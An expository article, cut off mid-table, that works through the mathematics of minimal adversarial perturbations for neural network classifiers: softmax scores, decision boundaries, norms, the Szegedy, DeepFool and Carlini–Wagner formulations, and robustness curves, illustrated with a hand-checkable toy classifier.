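# Neural network classifiers as differentiable functions, and the smallest perturbation that changes a label

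## How a neural network turns an input into a label

A neural network classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers as input and assigns it one label from a fixed set. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits can take a 28-by-28 greyscale picture as a list of 784 brightness values between 0 and 1, one for each pixel, and label it as one of the ten digits. People also use such classifiers to recognise things such as spoken words, malicious software and objects in photographs.

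Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that adding a barely visible pattern to an image can change the label an accurate classifier gives it. They found these patterns by treating the network as a function and searching for the smallest change to the input that produces a different label. Defining that search precisely requires a few ideas from calculus and geometry, starting with the function the network computes.

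### Scores, probabilities and the label

The calculation runs in layers. Write the input as a vector x with n entries. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases), and then applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to every entry of the result. The next layer does the same to that output, with weights and biases of its own. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) leaves the activation function out of the last layer, so that a network with one hidden layer reads

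f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where σ is the activation function. Deeper networks nest more layers inside. Without σ, the whole stack would reduce to one matrix multiplication plus a constant, however many layers it had.

The result is a function f from R^n to R^c, where c is the number of classes. Its c outputs are the class scores, or logits. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) uses a typical small case, a digit classifier with 784 inputs and ten outputs.

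A score can be any number, positive or negative. To turn scores into probabilities, the network applies the softmax function, which gives class k the probability

p_k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_c)).

These values are all positive and add up to 1, and a larger score always gives a larger probability, according to the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025). The label is the class with the highest score, which is also the class with the highest probability, so it is the same before and after softmax.

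Scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become probabilities of 0.426, 0.316 and 0.258. Scores of 5.6, 5.3 and 5.1 give the same probabilities, because an amount added to every score cancels out of the formula. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between scores, and the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Multiplying the original scores by 10, to get 6, 3 and 1, leaves the highest-scoring class the same but raises its probability to about 0.95.

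### What training makes the scores approximate

Training adjusts the weights and biases until a loss, a number that measures error, is small on average over a set of labelled examples. Gradient methods cannot reduce a loss that is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, because it is not differentiable. *ELM* (2022) explains that the usual substitute is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that softmax gives to the correct class. With the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the cross-entropy is 0.853 if the first class is correct and 1.353 if the third is.

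Minimising the average cross-entropy loss pushes the outputs towards the true class probabilities. Suppose a certain kind of smudged digit is really a 4 in seven cases out of ten and a 9 in the other three. If the network gives "4" the probability q and "9" the rest, its average loss on such digits is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). This loss is 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.765 at q = 0.9, and it reaches its minimum, 0.611, at q = 0.7. The same holds for any number of classes, because average cross-entropy equals the entropy of the true distribution, which the weights cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the predicted and true probabilities agree. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) therefore treats minimising cross-entropy as equivalent to minimising this divergence. So softmax outputs approximate the probability of each class given the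 input, and the scores approximate the logarithm of that probability, up to a shared constant.

The quality of the approximation depends on conditions that real training does not meet. The guarantee applies to the best of all possible predictors on the full population of inputs. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) points out that practitioners search only among networks of a limited size, using algorithms that should find approximate local minima at best. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) says that with little data the guarantee is "far from being reached". The probabilities also depend on how common each class was in the training data, which may differ from how common it is in use.

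The average loss gives no weight to inputs that never occur, so it does not determine the network's scores for them. This matters here because a slightly altered photograph may well be such an input. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *The Robustness of Deep Networks*, stress that the nearest image with a different label can lie outside the set of images that the data distribution produces.

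### Surfaces, regions and boundaries

The output surface of a class is the graph of the score the network gives that class at every possible input. With two inputs, the surface can be drawn as a landscape, with the inputs as the two horizontal directions and the score as the height. The definition is the same with 784 inputs, though the surface is then impossible to draw.

A classifier small enough to check by hand will serve as the recurring example. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and three classes with the scores

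A = x1, B = x2, C = 1 − x1 − x2.

The network has no hidden layer, so its three surfaces are planes. The plane of A rises from 0 at the left edge of the square to 1 at the right edge, and the plane of B rises from 0 at the bottom edge to 1 at the top. The plane of C slopes down along the diagonal from 1 at the corner (0, 0) to −1 at the corner (1, 1). The three scores always add up to 1, but they are not probabilities, because C's score can be negative. At the point (0.6, 0.3), the scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the label is A.

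The highest of the three planes at each point gives the label, so the view from directly above is a map of the labels. C is highest in a four-sided region at the corner (0, 0), covering one sixth of the square. A is highest in the lower right and B in the upper left, each over five twelfths of the square. The planes of A and B cross where x1 = x2, those of A and C where 2·x1 + x2 = 1, and those of B and C where x1 + 2·x2 = 1. All three planes meet at a height of 1/3 above the point (1/3, 1/3).

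A decision region is the set of inputs to which the network gives a particular label. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) defines the decision boundary as the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest score. A tie below the highest score doesn't count, because the label doesn't change there. At (0.2, 0.2), for example, the toy classifier's A and B tie at 0.2, but C scores 0.6, so crossing the line x1 = x2 at that point leaves the label the same. With only two classes, a single function is enough, the difference between the two scores, and the boundary is the set of inputs where it equals zero.

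The margin at an input is the score of the current class minus the highest score among the others. At (0.6, 0.3) it is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, and it shrinks to zero at the boundary. The margin is a difference in score, not a distance, so an input with a large margin may still be close to the boundary. Multiplying all three toy scores by 10, for example, raises the margin at (0.6, 0.3) to 3 but leaves every boundary where it was. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* distinguishes the "classification margin", a difference in score, from the "geometric margin", a distance in the input space.

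### In what sense the scores are differentiable

A function is differentiable at a point if a linear function approximates it there with an error that shrinks faster than the size of the step. Matrix multiplication and addition are differentiable everywhere. By the chain rule, a composition of differentiable functions is differentiable, so a network that combines these operations with a differentiable activation function is also differentiable. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and newer activation functions such as the SiLU, t/(1 + e^(−t)), are smooth, so the outputs of networks that use them are smooth functions of the input.

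The ReLU, one of the most popular activation functions, returns t when t is positive and 0 otherwise, so it has a kink at zero. A ReLU network is continuous and piecewise linear. Its input space divides into regions, each score is a plane (or the higher-dimensional equivalent) over each region, and the planes join along creases. Deep networks can have exponentially more pieces than shallow ones. The gradient is constant inside a piece and usually changes abruptly at a crease. Since the creases have zero total volume, a ReLU network is differentiable almost everywhere. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) includes a proof that the chain rule gives the true derivative at almost every input.

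Software can compute the wrong slope at a crease. The function 2t − max(t, 0) + max(−t, 0) equals t for every t, so its slope is 1 everywhere. But PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, sets the slope of the ReLU at zero to 0, so it computes a slope of 2 at t = 0. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) points out this error. Inputs rarely sit exactly on a crease, so the error mostly matters to people who want exact results.

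Studying a trained classifier involves holding the weights fixed and differentiating with respect to the input, whereas training holds the examples fixed and changes the weights. The input gradient of a class score is a vector with n entries, each giving the rate at which the score changes as one input number changes and the others stay fixed. Stacking the gradients of all c scores gives the Jacobian, a table with c rows and n columns, which Papernot and colleagues call the "forward derivative". For the toy classifier, its rows are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (−1, −1) for C at every point of the square.

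*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) shows that a function's gradient points in the direction in which the function rises fastest for a given straight-line distance, and that it is perpendicular to the set of inputs that share the same function value. In the toy classifier, A's lead over B is x1 − x2. The gradient of this lead is (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the line x1 = x2, where the two classes tie.

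A differentiable function can be arbitrarily steep. Papernot and colleagues trained a network with two inputs, two hidden sigmoid units and one output to compute the logical AND of its inputs, each rounded to 0 or 1. The network's output is a smooth function of its inputs, but it rises from 0.11 at the input (1, 0.37) to 0.95 at (1, 0.43). Changing the second input by 0.06 therefore moves the output across the rounding threshold.

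### Three functions that are easy to confuse

The class scores, the loss and the label are all functions of the input, and they are easy to confuse. The scores of the networks that Szegedy and colleagues studied are continuous, so their statement that networks learn input-output mappings that are "fairly discontinuous to a significant extent" can be literally true only of the label. The same paper derives limits on how much each layer of one network can amplify a small change. Its formal set-up does distinguish a classifier that returns a discrete label from a continuous loss.

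For the toy classifier at (0.6, 0.3), with A as the correct class, the three compare as follows.

| Function of the input | Value | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Class scores A, B, C | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, −1) |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.853 | (−0.83, 0.06) |
| Label | A | (0, 0) |

The label is constant inside each decision region and jumps at the boundary. If the classes are numbered, the gradient of the label is zero at almost every input and undefined at the jumps, so it does not indicate where the boundary lies.

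The loss does have a useful gradient. By the chain rule, it is the softmax probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the correct class's entry, multiplied by the transposed Jacobian. But this gradient mixes all the classes together, so the direction that raises the loss fastest can differ from the one that most quickly reduces the correct class's lead over the runner-up. In the toy case, the loss rises fastest when x1 is lowered and x2 is left nearly alone, because raising x2 increases B's score but decreases C's by the same amount, and the two effects almost cancel. A's lead over B falls fastest along (−1, 1), which lowers x1 and raises x2 equally.

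The loss gradient can also become tiny while the scores remain steep. Multiplying the toy scores by 100 brings the probability of A at (0.6, 0.3) to within about one part in ten trillion of 1. The loss gradient then has a length of around 10^(−11), although the score gradients have grown a hundredfold and the boundary has not moved. A nearly flat loss around an input is therefore no evidence that the boundary is far away.

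### Measuring the size of a change

A perturbation is a vector added to an input. A norm is a rule for measuring its size, and four such rules are in common use. The l0 size is the number of entries that change. (It is not strictly a norm, since doubling a perturbation does not double the count.) The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the l2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change. Which of two perturbations is larger can depend on the rule, as two changes to a 784-pixel digit show.

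| Perturbation | l0 | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel changes by 0.1 | 784 | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| One pixel changes by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The single-pixel change is the smaller of the two in l0, l1 and l2, but ten times as large as the other in l-infinity. Szegedy and colleagues minimised the l2 norm. Papernot and colleagues counted altered pixels, and reported that changing an average of 4.02% of a digit's pixels, about 32 out of 784, was enough to give it a label they chose. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues concede that l2 may not be a realistic measure of what an attacker would do to an image, but they use it because it measures ordinary length, which makes the geometry of the boundary easiest to analyse.

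## Defining misclassification as a smallest change to the input

Szegedy and colleagues wrote their search as a constrained minimisation: of all the changes that give an input a chosen label, find the shortest. Let x be the original input, r the perturbation, label(x + r) the label of the changed input, and t the target, meaning the label that the search is trying to reach. The problem is

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to label(x + r) = t and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^n.

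The objective, ‖r‖₂, is the Euclidean length of the perturbation. The label constraint, label(x + r) = t, requires the network to give the changed input the target label. The box constraint, x + r ∈ [0, 1]^n, keeps every pixel between black and white. If x already has the label t, the solution is r = 0, so the problem is only interesting when t differs from the label of x.

In the toy classifier, the point (0.6, 0.3) has the label A. The nearest point where B's score equals A's is (0.45, 0.45), so the shortest perturbation for target B is (−0.15, 0.15), with a length of 0.212. For target C it is (−0.2, −0.1), which leads to (0.4, 0.2) and has a length of 0.224. These lengths are almost equal, even though A's score is 0.3 above B's and 0.5 above C's, because the gap between A and C can shrink faster per unit of distance than the gap between A and B.

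### Any other label, or any wrong label

Often the question is only whether the label changes, not what it changes to. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) therefore replaces the target with the condition label(x + r) ≠ label(x). This is the untargeted form, and the paper calls the length of its solution the robustness of the classifier at x. The untargeted minimum is the smallest of the targeted minima, so at (0.6, 0.3) it is 0.212, with B as the new label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes computing it by running a targeted search for every label and keeping the closest result.

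The nearest label can depend on the norm. At (0.6, 0.3), C is closer than B in the l1 norm. Lowering x1 by 0.25 produces a tie between A and C, while a tie between A and B requires a total change of at least 0.3.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) requires the perturbed input to receive a label other than the true label y. This is the same as requiring a changed label if the network classifies the original input correctly. If the network already gets the input wrong, the minimal perturbation is zero, so, as Carlini and Wagner point out, a classifier with 80% accuracy has a distance of zero on 20% of its inputs.

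| Formulation | Label constraint | Norm | Box constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | label(x + r) = t | l2 | yes |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | label(x + r) ≠ label(x) | l2, extended to others | no |
| Scionis and colleagues | label(x + r) ≠ y | l0, l1, l2 or l-infinity | yes |

### Which inputs are allowed

Leaving out the box constraint can make the minimum too small. For the toy input (0.9, 0), labeled A, the nearest point where another class ties with A is (0.58, −0.16), at a distance of 0.358, but this point is outside the box because its second entry is negative. The nearest such point inside the box is (0.5, 0), at a distance of 0.4. The same thing can happen with digit images, because many of their pixels are exactly 0, which is black, and can't be made darker.

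Stored images also have only 256 brightness levels per pixel. Carlini and Wagner solve the problem as if brightness were continuous, round the result to the nearest level, and search further if rounding has undone the misclassification. They note that earlier researchers could mostly ignore rounding because their perturbations were much larger than one brightness level.

Data other than images can need more complex constraints. In a loan application, for example, the debt-to-income ratio has to agree with the debt and the income. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) adds a general condition g(x + r) ≤ b, where g can be any differentiable function with one or more outputs. The box constraint is a special case. Adding a constraint can only remove candidate perturbations, so the minimum size either stays the same or increases.

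### Several solutions, or none

Szegedy and colleagues mention that the minimiser might not be unique, and the toy classifier shows why. At (0.2, 0.2) the label is C, and the classifier treats x1 and x2 symmetrically. The perturbation (0.16, 0.08) reaches a tie with A, and (0.08, 0.16) reaches a tie with B. Both have length 0.179, and no shorter perturbation changes the label, so more than one perturbation attains the boundary distance at this input.

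A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. When the scores are linear, the region of any one label is convex, so for a fixed target there is exactly one nearest point in l2. The set of all inputs whose label is different from the original input's is usually not convex. For example, the toy classifier gives (0.37, 0.28) the label A and (0.28, 0.37) the label B, but it gives the point halfway between them the label C, so the inputs not labelled C do not form a convex set. Tabacof and Valle (2015) point out in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* that the untargeted problem is non-convex even for a linear classifier. In a deep network, even the region of a single target may be non-convex.

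If r is a minimal perturbation, the target class always ties with another class for the highest score at x + r. If the target scored higher than every other class there, it would still do so after we shrank r slightly, because the scores are continuous. This shorter perturbation would also give the target label, so r would not be minimal.

At a tie, the label depends on an arbitrary rule for breaking ties. If the toy classifier labels ties between A and B as A, the perturbation (−0.15, 0.15) leaves the label unchanged, but every slightly longer step in the same direction changes it. So there is no shortest perturbation that changes the label, just as there is no smallest number greater than 0. The lengths of the perturbations that change the label still have an infimum, the largest number that none of them falls below, which is 0.212 here. The boundary distance is strictly this infimum, though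 most papers write "min".

Researchers handle the tie in different ways. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their search often ended on the boundary, so they multiply the final perturbation by 1.02. In the toy case this overshoot gives (0.447, 0.453), where B leads A by 0.006. Nishad and colleagues, who work with two classes, require the score to pass zero by about 0.0001. Carlini and Wagner's method has an adjustable minimum lead for the target, which they set to zero in their attacks. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) warns that an image produced with a lead of zero may lose its new label if it is changed slightly again.

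### Replacing the label with a loss

Because the label's gradient is zero almost everywhere, Szegedy and colleagues replaced the label constraint with a continuous loss that is small when the network favours the target. They solved

minimise λ‖r‖ + loss(x + r, t) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^n,

where λ is a positive weight. (They write the weight as c, which here already stands for the number of classes.) This is a penalty form: a perturbation that misses the target is now allowed, but it adds to the total. For each value of λ they ran L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based minimiser, and then checked whether the result had the target label.

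The weight sets the balance between a short perturbation and a low loss, so the search has to find the right value. The paper describes looking for the "minimum c > 0" that gives the target label. With the weight on the length, this is the wrong direction. Let r₁ be the minimiser for λ₁, and r₂ the minimiser for a larger weight λ₂. Each is at least as good as the other at its own weight, so

λ₁‖r₁‖ + loss₁ ≤ λ₁‖r₂‖ + loss₂

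λ₂‖r₂‖ + loss₂ ≤ λ₂‖r₁‖ + loss₁.

Adding the two lines and cancelling the losses gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(‖r₂‖ − ‖r₁‖) ≤ 0. Since λ₂ is larger than λ₁, r₂ can't be longer than r₁. The largest weight that still produces a successful perturbation therefore produces the shortest one. As λ approaches zero, length hardly matters, and the minimiser moves to wherever in the box the loss is lowest, however far away.

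The word "minimum" would be correct if the weight were on the loss, and later papers put it there. Tabacof and Valle minimise the length plus C times the loss, and look for the smallest C that produces the target label. They start from a tiny C, double it until the label appears, and then repeatedly halve the interval between a value that fails and one that succeeds. Carlini and Wagner also choose the smallest successful weight on the loss. Dividing the 2013 objective by λ turns it into ‖r‖ + (1/λ)·loss, so the smallest weight on the loss corresponds to the largest λ. The 2013 wording looks like a slip in the description and gives no particular reason to doubt the results, since a search in the stated direction would have produced long perturbations, and the reported ones are barely visible.

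### When the penalty form is exact

Szegedy and colleagues also remark that the penalty method would give the exact solution if the loss were convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Linear classifiers meet this condition, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the input when the scores are linear, but the remark isn't true in general for linear classifiers with three or more classes.

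A minimiser of the penalty form is the shortest perturbation with its level of loss, because a shorter one with the same loss would have a lower total. The method therefore finds the nearest input with a loss of at most τ, for some τ. If the loss is convex, varying λ covers the possible values of τ. The result is the nearest input with the target label only if, for some τ, the set of inputs with a loss of at most τ has the same nearest point as the target's decision region.

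With two classes, the classifier assigns the target label exactly when the target's probability is above 1/2, which means its cross-entropy loss is below log 2, or 0.693. With c classes, a loss below log 2 still guarantees the target label, since no other class can then reach a probability of 1/2. But the target can also have the highest probability when that probability is barely above 1/c, if the other classes are almost equally likely. Its loss is then close to log c, which is 1.10 for three classes and 2.30 for ten.

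Two inputs to the toy classifier show the mismatch, with B as the target.

| Input | Label | Probability of B | Cross-entropy for target B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.34, 0.35) | B | 0.339 | 1.08 |
| (1, 0.99) | A | 0.466 | 0.76 |

The input with the lower loss has the wrong label. Any loss threshold high enough to include the input labeled B also includes this one, so no threshold picks out the region of B. The penalty form with cross-entropy therefore guarantees only an upper bound on the distance, even for a linear classifier with an exact solver.

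A loss built from score differences removes this problem. For target t, the loss is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of t, or zero if that difference is negative. It is zero exactly when no other class scores higher than t, so the inputs with zero loss are the region of t and its boundary. The loss is convex if the scores are linear. Carlini and Wagner compared seven replacements for the label constraint and found that this one worked best and cross-entropy worst. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), their formulation differs from the one from 2013 only in the choice of loss. Once the input has the target label, the score-difference loss is zero and the method minimises only the distance.

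Some of the other six replacements can be positive even when the input already has the target label, although Carlini and Wagner state that each is at most zero if and only if the input has that label. One of them is 0.5 minus the target's probability, with negative values replaced by zero. At (0.6, 0.3), the toy classifier assigns label A with a probability of 0.426, so this function is 0.074 for target A.

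A weakness of score differences is that they scale with the scores. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, warn that extreme scaling can hide useful gradients. They divide the difference between the correct class and its best rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. At (0.6, 0.3) this gives 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and multiplying every score by 10 leaves it at 0.6. The division doesn't change the sign, so the constraint still describes the same label change.

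### What the 2013 experiments found

Szegedy and colleagues applied the penalty method to several networks. Most of their measurements used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They measured distortion as the root mean square change per pixel, √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²/784), where x′ is the changed image. Multiplying by 28, the square root of 784, converts this to Euclidean length. The table gives the average distortion that reduced each model's accuracy on its training set to 0%.

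| MNIST model | Test error | Average distortion | Average l2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder features with softmax | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

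Weight decay is a training penalty on large weights. The linear model with the heaviest penalty made by far the most errors, yet it took the largest input changes to alter its labels, so accuracy and boundary distance are separate properties. All six distances are upper bounds on the true minimum, because the search was approximate and cross-entropy can miss the nearest label change even in the three linear models.

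Random noise had a much weaker effect than targeted changes, even when it was much larger, so the direction of a perturbation matters far more than its length. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% accuracy. Before any clipping to the valid range, noise of that size has a length of about 28, roughly 15 times the average length of the targeted changes for the network with 200 units per layer. In a closer comparison on a single network, with 100 units per layer, targeted changes with an average distortion of 0.058 caused errors on every training image, while noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused none and noise of 0.3 caused a 5% error rate.

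The experiments also show that perturbations that stop at a tie rarely cause errors in a second network. The researchers trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST training images, found minimal perturbations of test images for one network, and gave the changed images to the other. The second network misclassified only 5.9% of them. When the researchers stretched the perturbations to a distortion of 0.1, its error rose to 43%, compared with 2.8% for random noise of that size. One plausible explanation is that the two networks' boundaries lie in similar but not identical places, so a change that only just crosses one often falls short of the other.

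For photographs, the paper reports an average distortion of 0.0065 over 64 examples for AlexNet, an influential image classifier of the time. AlexNet labelled every changed picture shown in the paper as an ostrich. These results are for models from 2013 or earlier. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues test models built to resist such changes on the photograph collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and they report how accuracy falls as distance increases instead of a single average.

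### The same question at a fixed radius

Much of the literature fixes a radius ε in advance and asks whether any perturbation of at most that size changes the label. Rony and colleagues set the two problems side by side and note that solving the minimum-distance problem is equivalent to solving the fixed-radius problem for every ε. If the boundary distance at x is d, then a label change exists within every radius larger than d and within no radius smaller than d. (At a radius of exactly d, the answer depends on the rule for ties.)

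The fixed-radius question can also be put as a search for the worst loss in a ball, the set of all inputs within ε of x. For the loss, take the largest lead that any other class has over the correct class y:

M(ε) = the maximum over ‖r‖ ≤ ε and k ≠ y of f_k(x + r) − f_y(x + r).

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, prove that if M(ε) is positive, the perturbation that attains it causes a misclassification, and that otherwise no perturbation in the ball causes one. A larger ball contains every smaller one, so M never decreases as ε grows, and the boundary distance is the value of ε at which M passes zero.

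For the toy input (0.6, 0.3), M is −0.017 at a radius of 0.2 and 0.059 at a radius of 0.25, which is consistent with the distance of 0.212. At 0.25, class C has the largest lead, although B is the nearest label. The two searches give the same answer on whether a label change exists, but they can return different perturbations and labels.

This agreement depends on the choice of loss. With cross-entropy, the network may correctly classify the input in the ball that has the highest loss. Robey and colleagues compare two possible outputs of a network with many classes. In one, every class has nearly the same probability, with the correct class just ahead. In the other, the correct class has slightly less than 1/2 and a single rival has slightly more. With 1,000 classes the losses are about 6.9 and 0.69, so a search for the highest cross-entropy selects the first output, which is correct, and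 misses the second, which is an error. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the conclusion that maximising such a substitute loss can fail to find a misclassification even when the maximisation is perfect.

If the highest cross-entropy in the ball is below log 2, the correct class has a probability above 1/2 throughout the ball, so the label never changes. If it is above log c, where c is the number of classes, the correct class has a probability below 1/c at some input, so another class has a higher probability there. Between these values, the highest cross-entropy alone doesn't determine whether the label changes. This range is 0.69 to 2.30 for ten classes and 0.69 to 6.91 for 1,000 classes.

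### From distances to a robustness curve

The robustness curve gives the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly when it faces the worst perturbation of size up to ε. It follows directly from the distances. If dᵢ is the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong on input i, and there are N inputs, then

ρ(ε) = (number of inputs with dᵢ > ε) / N.

At ε = 0 this is ordinary accuracy, because inputs that are already misclassified have a distance of zero.

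Suppose the toy classifier is right about (0.2, 0.2), (0.6, 0.3) and (0.9, 0), whose distances are 0.179, 0.212 and 0.4, and wrong about a fourth input. The curve starts at 75%, drops to 50% at 0.179 and to 25% at 0.212, and reaches zero at 0.4. Each input contributes a strip of height 1/N and width dᵢ, so the area under the curve equals the average distance, here 0.198. An average like those reported in 2013 therefore gives the area under a curve but not its shape.

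The shape matters when comparing models because their ranking can change with the radius. For example, one classifier might have a distance of 0.3 on every input, and another 0.1 on half its inputs and 0.6 on the rest. The first scores 100% at a radius of 0.2 and 0% at 0.4, while the second scores 50% at both. Scionis and colleagues found such reversals in practice. When they changed the radius from the one used in a standard benchmark, 17 CIFAR-10 models shifted by at least five places in the l2 ranking. On ImageNet, all ten models shifted by at least two places in the l-infinity ranking.

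A practical search returns a distance at which it found a label change, which may be larger than the true minimum. Using these distances for dᵢ gives a curve that lies on or above the true one, so a measured curve can make a classifier look more robust than it is, but never less.

### Three meanings of misclassification

The formulations above all compare the new label with something known before the perturbation. None of them checks the correct label of the changed input. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three definitions of a successful perturbation, according to what the classifier's label for the new input x′ differs from:

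- the classifier's own label for x, which they call prediction change
- the true label of x, which they call corrupted instance
- the true label of x′, which they call error region.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use the prediction-change definition, while Scionis and colleagues use the corrupted-instance definition. These two agree whenever the classifier labels x correctly. The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree whenever the perturbation doesn't change the true label. If both conditions hold, all three definitions agree.

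A small example, from a family that Diochnos and colleagues analyse, shows how the three definitions differ. Each input is a pair of bits. The true label is x1, but the classifier has learned "x1 and x2", which is 1 only if both bits are 1. The last three columns give the smallest number of bits that must change under each definition.

| Input | True label | Classifier's label | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
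|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

From (0, 0), changing the first bit gives (1, 0). The true label is now 1, but the classifier still outputs 0, so it makes an error without changing its output. From (0, 1), changing the first bit gives (1, 1), where the classifier correctly changes its output. Even at (1, 1), where all the distances are equal, the definitions differ on which changes succeed. Changing either bit changes the classifier's output, but only changing the second bit produces an error.

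The gap can be much larger. For classifiers of this type, Diochnos and colleagues prove that the average prediction-change distance over all inputs is |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|), where |h| is the number of bits the classifier requires to be 1. This gives 1.25 for the table, matching the average of its prediction-change column. A classifier that requires 100 bits would average about 50, but its average error-region distance is at most 2 if the true label depends on only one bit. Prediction-change distance makes this classifier look very robust even though it is already wrong on about half of all inputs, because it almost always answers 0. On nearly all the other inputs, changing a single bit produces a mistake.

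The definitions also differ in extreme cases. A perfect classifier makes no errors, so its error-region distance is infinite. Its predicted label must still change somewhere, so its distance is finite under the other two definitions. A classifier that gives every input the same label has an infinite prediction-change distance, however often it is wrong.

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition because it is the only one of the three that always guarantees that the perturbed input is misclassified. It is also the hardest to apply. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, use the corrupted-instance definition instead, noting that error-region robustness usually can't be measured because nobody has labelled the perturbed inputs. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*,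 say that the definitions coincide in natural settings such as image classification. That is reasonable when the change is too faint to see, but a minimal perturbation can be visible, and then only a person looking at the changed image can confirm that its true label is the same.

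## What can be derived: the linear case and the local geometry

If the scores are linear functions of the input, a short formula gives the exact distance to the boundary. A deep network's scores are not linear, but a smooth function is close to linear near any point, so the same formula gives an estimate. The estimate's error depends on how much the scores curve between the input and the boundary.

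### The distance to a flat boundary

With two classes, only the difference between the scores matters. For a linear classifier it has the form

g(x) = w·x + b,

where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. The boundary, where g(x) = 0, is a line if there are two inputs. With more inputs it is a hyperplane, the flat equivalent in higher dimensions.

Adding r to the input changes g by w·r, so a perturbation that reaches the boundary must satisfy w·r = −g(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·r| is at most ‖w‖₂‖r‖₂. Hence

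‖r‖₂ ≥ |g(x)| / ‖w‖₂.

The two sides are equal when r is parallel to w, which gives the minimal perturbation r = −g(x)w/‖w‖₂². This perturbation is perpendicular to the hyperplane, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe it as a projection.

Support vector machines, an older family of classifiers, use the same distance. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) notes that the "margin" of a support vector machine is the smallest distance over all the training points, while the paper's measure of robustness is the average distance.

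With several classes, the current class has a separate lead g_k(x) over each other class k, with weights w_k. The label stays the same as long as all these leads are positive. Each lead is zero on its own hyperplane, so the decision region is a polyhedron. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary ends on the nearest face, so the distance to the boundary is the smallest value of g_k(x)/‖w_k‖₂ over all k.

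At (0.6, 0.3), the toy classifier's score for A exceeds its score for B by x1 − x2 = 0.3 and its score for C by 2·x1 + x2 − 1 = 0.5. The weights of these differences are (1, −1) and (2, 1), so the distances to the boundaries with B and C are 0.3/√2 = 0.212 and 0.5/√5 = 0.224, as given earlier.

If we ignore the box, the formula always gives the correct untargeted distance, but the distance it gives for a chosen target can be too small. At (0.5, 0.1) the label is A, and the nearest tie between A and B is at (0.3, 0.3), a distance of 0.283. But C scores 0.4 there, so the label is C. The nearest point of B's region is the corner (1/3, 1/3), at a distance of 0.287.

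### Other norms

The same argument works for other norms of r, with a different inequality. The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖*, is the largest value that w·r can take when r has norm 1. A perturbation of size ε can therefore change g by at most ε‖w‖*, and the distance to the hyperplane is |g(x)|/‖w‖*.

The l2 norm is its own dual. If the l-infinity norm limits every entry's change to ε, the best perturbation changes each entry by ε in whichever direction reduces g, reducing g by ε times the l1 norm of w in total. If the l1 norm limits the total change, the best perturbation puts all of it on the entry with the largest weight in absolute value, so the dual norm is the l-infinity norm. For the toy input (0.6, 0.3), this gives the following distances.

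| Norm of the perturbation | Norm of the weights | Distance to B | Distance to C |
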